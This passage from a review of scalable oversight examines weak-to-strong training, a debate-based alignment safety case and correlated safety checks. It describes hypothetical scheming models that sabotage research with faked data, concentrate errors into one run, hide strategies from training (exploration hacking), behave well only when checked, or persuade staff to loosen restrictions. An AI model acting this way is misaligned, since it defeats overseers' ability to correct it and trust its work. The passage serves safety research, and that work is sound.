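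Tests by Le and colleagues give some indirect evidence. When they moved reward models to preference data from a new source, plain weak-to-strong training fell 6.4 points short of the ceiling. Reward models trained on correct labels also fell 5.2 points short, so the weak labels accounted for only 1.2 points. A penalty called ANCHOR, which keeps the student's internal activations close to those of the pretrained model, reduced that 1.2 to 0.2. ANCHOR also helped when the reward model had to pick the best of four responses. But the new data came from existing collections, and four responses offer little opportunity to find a reward model's mistakes.

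*Weak-to-Strong Search* (2024) did use reinforcement learning, but with a different kind of reward. The reward compared how likely a text was under two GPT-2 models, one of them tuned to write with positive sentiment. Larger models trained on this reward scored higher than the tuned GPT-2. A weak reward can therefore remain useful under optimization on an easy task, but no strong model in this experiment had learned from weak labels. Anthropic's assistant trained with a label-free reward model is closer to what Leike had in mind, but it was graded by another reward model, which could have missed the same errors.

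A direct test would use problems with known answers, as Google DeepMind did for debate. Researchers could train one reward model on weak labels, another on labels from debate, and a third on correct labels. They could then train an agent against each and see when its accuracy began to fall while its reward kept rising. Le and colleagues leave this kind of reinforcement learning to future work. Adding a trained critic to each run would show whether debate can expose mistakes that a reward model learned from its supervisor.

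## A safety case built on debate, and where it depends on generalization

Before deploying a model, a developer needs to know how much harm its remaining errors could do, which an accuracy score doesn't show. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Industries where failures can kill people have long used safety cases, and some AI companies have promised to produce them.

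Reviewers test a safety case by looking for defeaters, which are claims that would undermine one of its steps if true. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) lists several in a Google DeepMind safety case. That case concluded that a model could not cause severe harm even if misaligned, but its reasoning covered only harm through scheming in one internal setting.

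Google DeepMind's safety case rests on the claim that a model lacks the ability to do harm. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, consider a model that has the ability, and ask what a developer would have to show to trust it anyway. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises AI safety cases for justifying systems after developers have built them, but the debate sketch partly avoids this because its main evidence would be theory about how to train the model. Buhl and colleagues say the argument is "not strong with current techniques". As of October 2026, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) had found no documented case of a leading AI company using such scalable oversight protocols in production.

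### An AI researcher in an offline datacentre

In the sketch, an AI company uses a slightly superhuman model for its own research. One copy answers questions from staff and cannot run code. Another works in a datacentre with no outside connection. It receives a research question, does one or two weeks' worth of human work in perhaps 12 hours, and sends back something like a research paper. The company then resets the datacentre. The sketch focuses on the risk that the model sabotages the research, for example by basing a paper on faked data.

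The developers train the model with a method such as prover-estimator debate and continue the training while the model works. They have to defend four claims:

| Claim | What it rests on | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Training has produced debaters that play close to their best | Whether training explored enough strategies | Nobody knows how to guarantee this |
| When both debaters play that well, their answers are mostly correct | The debate game and its judges | Judges may make systematic errors |
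| The error rate stays low in deployment | Honesty persisting, with continued training | Training corrects an error only after it happens |
| The remaining errors cannot cause unacceptable harm | Limits on what the model can do | Those limits may not hold |

For the second claim, the developers compare the model's answers with those of an imaginary process, because they can't compare them directly with the truth. In this process, a judge assesses every argument and counterargument, which would take far too much work to do in practice. The developers need a proof that debate gives nearly the same answers as this process, and separate evidence that the process finds the truth. The theorems about debate address only the first requirement. The second depends on human judgment, and in Carro and colleagues' main experiment only 57.6% of people's verdicts were right after a debate.

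The fourth claim depends on how many errors occur in a single run. Suppose sabotage takes at least five bad actions in a run of 1,000, and the model's error rate is 0.1%. If errors are independent, only about 0.4% of runs will contain five or more. But a model that chose when to err could do much more damage at the same average rate. Over 1,000 runs, an error rate of 0.1% allows 1,000 bad actions, and the model could put them all in one run. In its research agenda, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) describes such strategic control of errors as the worst case for safety.

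Resetting the datacentre is meant to make coordination between runs harder. A co-author, posting on a forum as Marie_DB, called the fourth claim the weakest part of the sketch, partly because the model might persuade staff to relax the restrictions.

### Whether the debaters tried hard enough

Reinforcement learning can strengthen only behaviour that a model tries, so a debater that never points out a certain kind of flaw never earns a reward for doing so. Exploration hacking means deliberately avoiding some strategies so that training will not reinforce them. The first claim therefore needs an exploration guarantee, which is evidence that neither debater is passing up large rewards.

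One proposed test freezes one debater and trains its opponent further. If the frozen debater's reward hardly falls, the opponent was probably already playing close to its best. Another test takes many samples from a model the developers trust, to estimate how much a debater should gain from more exploration. Buhl and colleagues do not know how to turn such tests into a robust guarantee, and expect that doing so will require new ways of examining a model's internals. They still consider such a guarantee easier to achieve than preventing scheming directly, because reward, unlike scheming, is well defined.

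A commenter on the forum version of *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* objects that a complete guarantee would be nearly as hard as the original goal. Suppose a model knows a password that people could check but that it would never produce by chance. A complete guarantee would have to ensure that the model reveals the password and anything else it knows that people could verify. Debate would then depend on solving much of the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. The commenter does think partial solutions are feasible at some levels of ability.

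Debaters may also miss good strategies without deliberately hiding them. Google DeepMind's critic learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones, but was slow to learn how to show the judge the difference. A plateau in reward alone can't show a developer whether debaters are hiding good strategies or failing to find them.

### A judge that has to imitate people

The sketch sends every answer and action of a working model to debate. People cannot judge them all, so the judge is a model that simulates human judgment. It learns from questions people have answered and has to generalize to the questions that debates reach.

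In this safety case, the judge is supposed to predict human beliefs, because debate should have reduced the dispute to a question people answer correctly. By contrast, a reporter that predicted human beliefs in the vault thought experiment was a failure. The judge can still be wrong if people are wrong or if it predicts their beliefs inaccurately. It might also misrepresent human views deliberately. Buhl and colleagues hope to show that it lacks the ability to do so, but are unsure whether that argument would work for a capable judge.

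Another commenter on *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* worried that debaters will lead the judge, simulated or real, to questions unlike any that people have considered. Irving replied that a protocol could report uncertainty when the questions differ too much from those people usually answer well. An analogy in the discussion is Newtonian physics, whose limits began to appear long before anyone had a better theory. Debaters might likewise be able to show that a human theory does not cover a question, even if they could not explain the theory that should replace it. Reporting uncertainty in such cases would keep out some false answers but also leave some of the model's latent knowledge unused.

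### Honesty between updates

The third claim also involves generalization, because the company uses the model's answers before the next round of training can correct it. Let $\rho$ be the most harm one decision can do, $k$ the number of decisions between updates, $T$ the total number of decisions, and $\varepsilon'$ the error rate that remains after training. Buhl and colleagues suggest a bound on the total loss, compared with an aligned system, of the form

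$$O\big(\rho k\sqrt{T} + \rho\,\varepsilon' T\big)$$

The first term reflects the delay before training corrects new errors, and its average per decision shrinks as $T$ grows. The second term reflects errors that debate training never removes, and its average per decision stays the same. More frequent updates reduce only the first term.

If one decision could cause a catastrophe, $\rho$ is too large for either term to be acceptable. The model must then behave well the first time it encounters a new situation, because later training would come too late. Buhl and colleagues suggest debating candidate actions before the model carries one out, which would lower the risk but not remove it. They leave open how far honest answers to questions would generalize to aligned actions.

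### Two kinds of generalization

Suppose debates have settled whether 10,000 programs are safe, and the model then judges a million similar programs without debate. The developers can pick 300 of the million at random and hold debates on them. If they find no errors in the model's judgments, they can be 95% confident that its error rate is below about 1%, provided the debate verdicts are reliable. If they find errors, they can train the model on those programs.

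Weak-to-strong training has to generalize from questions people can check to questions they can't. A random sample of the uncheckable questions doesn't help, because nobody can mark the answers. A footnote in *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight* treats generalizing from training to deployment as quite different from weak-to-strong generalization, though similar techniques might help with both.

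*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, which shares three of the sketch's four authors, returns to this distinction. It treats the change from training to deployment as the smaller concern, since developers can continue training on new data. The greater concern is training on a measurable substitute for the real task. For example, developers might train a model to predict the results of existing honesty tests, hoping it can then design an experiment that reveals whether another model is honest. If the existing tests don't measure honesty well, the model may learn to predict their results very accurately but learn little about honesty.

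*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) acknowledges a similar limit. It measured progress with public benchmarks and automated audits, and it warns that the gains may not extend to open-ended research that is hard to supervise.

Debate could make some of these questions checkable, which would let developers test whether the model had generalized correctly. But a debate about whether a model is safe may end with a question such as whether an experiment on a different model is relevant, and experts could disagree about that too. Breaking the original question into smaller ones helps only if the smaller ones are easier to judge.

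### The leap of faith

Developers who rely on weak-to-strong training alone for tasks they cannot evaluate are taking the "leap of faith" that Leike warned about, although very expensive evaluations may settle a few of the hard cases. They risk more than honest mistakes, because a superhuman model would probably understand when they were taking this leap, and that is a particularly natural time for it to turn against them. *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight* therefore recommends other uses for the method, such as validating a model trained with assisted oversight or reducing the human supervision that such training needs.

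The debate sketch depends less on generalization in its intended setting, where an opponent still challenges every answer and a judge evaluates it. If the stakes were high, the sketch would also have to rely on behaviour that developers had no safe opportunity to correct.

### Harder questions or different subjects

Ansh Radhakrishnan suggests avoiding part of the leap by relying on domain generalization, from one subject to another of similar difficulty, rather than difficulty generalization, from easy questions to hard ones. Designing secure cryptography may be as hard as making AI safe, but people have spent much longer learning to evaluate cryptography. Developers could train a model on difficult cryptographic problems with reliable human feedback, then ask it to work on AI safety.

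Radhakrishnan expects this to be easier than training on weak labels and hoping for better answers to harder questions, but says that is far from guaranteed. The comparison depends on AI safety resembling another branch of computer science. If it is more like population ethics, generalizing to a new subject could be harder than generalizing to harder questions. Radhakrishnan thinks developers will eventually need difficulty generalization as well, perhaps after AI has helped with much of the safety research.

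Later experiments give mixed evidence. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) divided questions from six benchmarks into ten levels of difficulty. Training at one level helped much less as the test questions moved further from that level, whether easier or harder. This supports Radhakrishnan's doubts about relying on difficulty generalization.

*Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) provides contrary evidence. Most training methods improved performance on harder versions of a task, such as making five-step plans after training on three-step plans. But when only the task's representation changed, the benefit was almost zero or even negative. A two-stage training curriculum produced much better transfer. A new representation differs from a new subject, so the result does not refute Radhakrishnan, but it shows that an apparently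 modest change can limit transfer more than extra difficulty does.

A supervisor can also be unfamiliar with the subject. Jeon and colleagues give the example of a radiologist who misreads scans from an unfamiliar machine. In their image experiments, students often did worse than their supervisors when the supervisors had been trained on different images. Radhakrishnan's proposal avoids this particular problem because people would supervise only the subject they understand.

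### When a model conceals what it knows

Neither kind of generalization is easy to test if the model behaves differently when it expects people to check its work. Radhakrishnan notes that models could probably distinguish the subjects used for training and testing from the ones developers care about. A scheming model could then perform well on cryptography but cause problems in AI safety research.

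How much a good score should reassure developers depends on how likely a concealing model would be to get the same score. Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{P(\text{concealing}\mid\text{pass})}{P(\text{honest}\mid\text{pass})} = \frac{P(\text{concealing})}{P(\text{honest})}\times\frac{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{concealing})}{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{honest})}$$

Suppose the developers initially think there is a 10% chance that a model is concealing something, and an honest model would always pass the test. If a concealing model would pass half the time, a pass lowers the probability to about 5%. If it would pass 99% of the time, a pass lowers the probability only to 9.9%. More questions of the same kind would add little evidence if the model could recognise them all as checkable.

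*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four leading models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants, and found no confirmed instances. This is evidence against a ready tendency to sabotage, but weaker evidence against a tendency to sabotage only where the model expects to succeed.

Carlsmith (2025), in *Giving AIs safe motivations*, calls the underlying problem "generalization without room for mistakes". Developers cannot safely give a model a real chance to cause a catastrophe to see what it does. Carlsmith proposes making the model follow instructions where it can't do serious harm, confirming that it isn't faking, and studying how its behaviour generalizes before relying on it elsewhere. Carlsmith thinks a key open question for the first step is whether scalable oversight is viable.

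A high score under weak-to-strong training shows that the model can answer checkable questions correctly, but not that it will report what it knows about questions humans cannot check. Radhakrishnan finds it unclear how anyone could become confident that the method works on a scheming model, but does not think this necessarily rules the method out.

Debate can provide stronger evidence that a fault exists than that none does. If a debater quotes the line of code that sends private files to an outside server, an engineer can confirm the fault whatever the debater's motives. If neither debater mentions a fault, the engineer learns much less, because both may have missed one or kept quiet about it. An exploration guarantee would make their silence better evidence that the code has no fault.

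Both methods may also look better in experiments than they are. UK AISI warns that alignment methods may work unusually well on tasks that people can easily supervise. Experiments on those tasks could miss failures that appear only on harder ones, even if the model conceals nothing.

### Several checks that fail together

One reply to these doubts is Leike's argument that each added check makes consistent lying harder. But checks help less when they fail in the same cases. Suppose that with probability $q$ some shared condition defeats every safety method, and that otherwise each of $n$ methods fails independently with probability $m$. The probability that all of them fail is

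$$q + (1-q)\,m^n$$

With $q = 1\%$ and $m = 10\%$, one method fails about 11% of the time, two fail together 2% of the time, and three fail together 1.1% of the time. Adding more methods of the same kind can never bring the joint failure rate below 1%. At that point, a developer would gain more from a method that the shared condition does not defeat.

The debate sketch, which uses a research paper only if it survives $n$ separate debates, has a similar limitation. A false paper with a 30% chance of surviving each debate would survive four independent ones 0.8% of the time. But if the paper relied on a mistaken belief that the judge always held, it could survive all four. Repetition also rejects more sound papers. A sound paper with a 95% chance of passing each debate would pass all four only 81% of the time.

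*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* compares seven alignment methods against seven general conditions in which they might fail. It judges debate and weak-to-strong training to be vulnerable to the same five:

- Abilities improve extremely far or in sudden jumps.
- AI systems collude.
- Training on a narrow bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, makes a model misbehave more widely.
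- Checking work is not much easier than doing it.
- Lessons from alignment training generalize in dangerous ways.

These judgments are exploratory, and methods that share a vulnerability need not always fail at the same time. Debate and weak-to-strong training differ mainly on deceptive alignment, where a model pretends to share its developers' goals. The paper rates debate as resistant to this and weak-to-strong training as vulnerable. However, it bases debate's rating on theorems in which honest strategies succeed, and a deceptive model might not play as those theorems require. This is why Buhl and colleagues ask for exploration guarantees. The paper suggests pairing debate with representation engineering, which finds and changes a model's internal representations of concepts such as honesty. By its ratings, dangerous generalization is the only failure condition that debate and representation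 engineering share.

Using models from different companies may not make checks independent either, since Goel and colleagues found that capable models tend to share mistakes. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment in which five coding agents, using 23 models and three programming languages, wrote 48 programs to the same specification. The programs had many failures in common. If the models that write, review and test a program all overlook the same flaw, three stages of checking may be little better than one.

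The evidence in a safety case can be correlated too. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* imagines ten research papers that each suggest a new model is not scheming. Together they look convincing, but they may all rely on the same theory of how models behave. If that theory is wrong, all ten could mislead, even if each reports its results correctly. Existing debate protocols have no satisfactory way to combine uncertain, correlated evidence. Developers can measure how often their checks fail together on questions with known answers, but checks that fail separately there may still fail together on questions whose answers nobody can verify.
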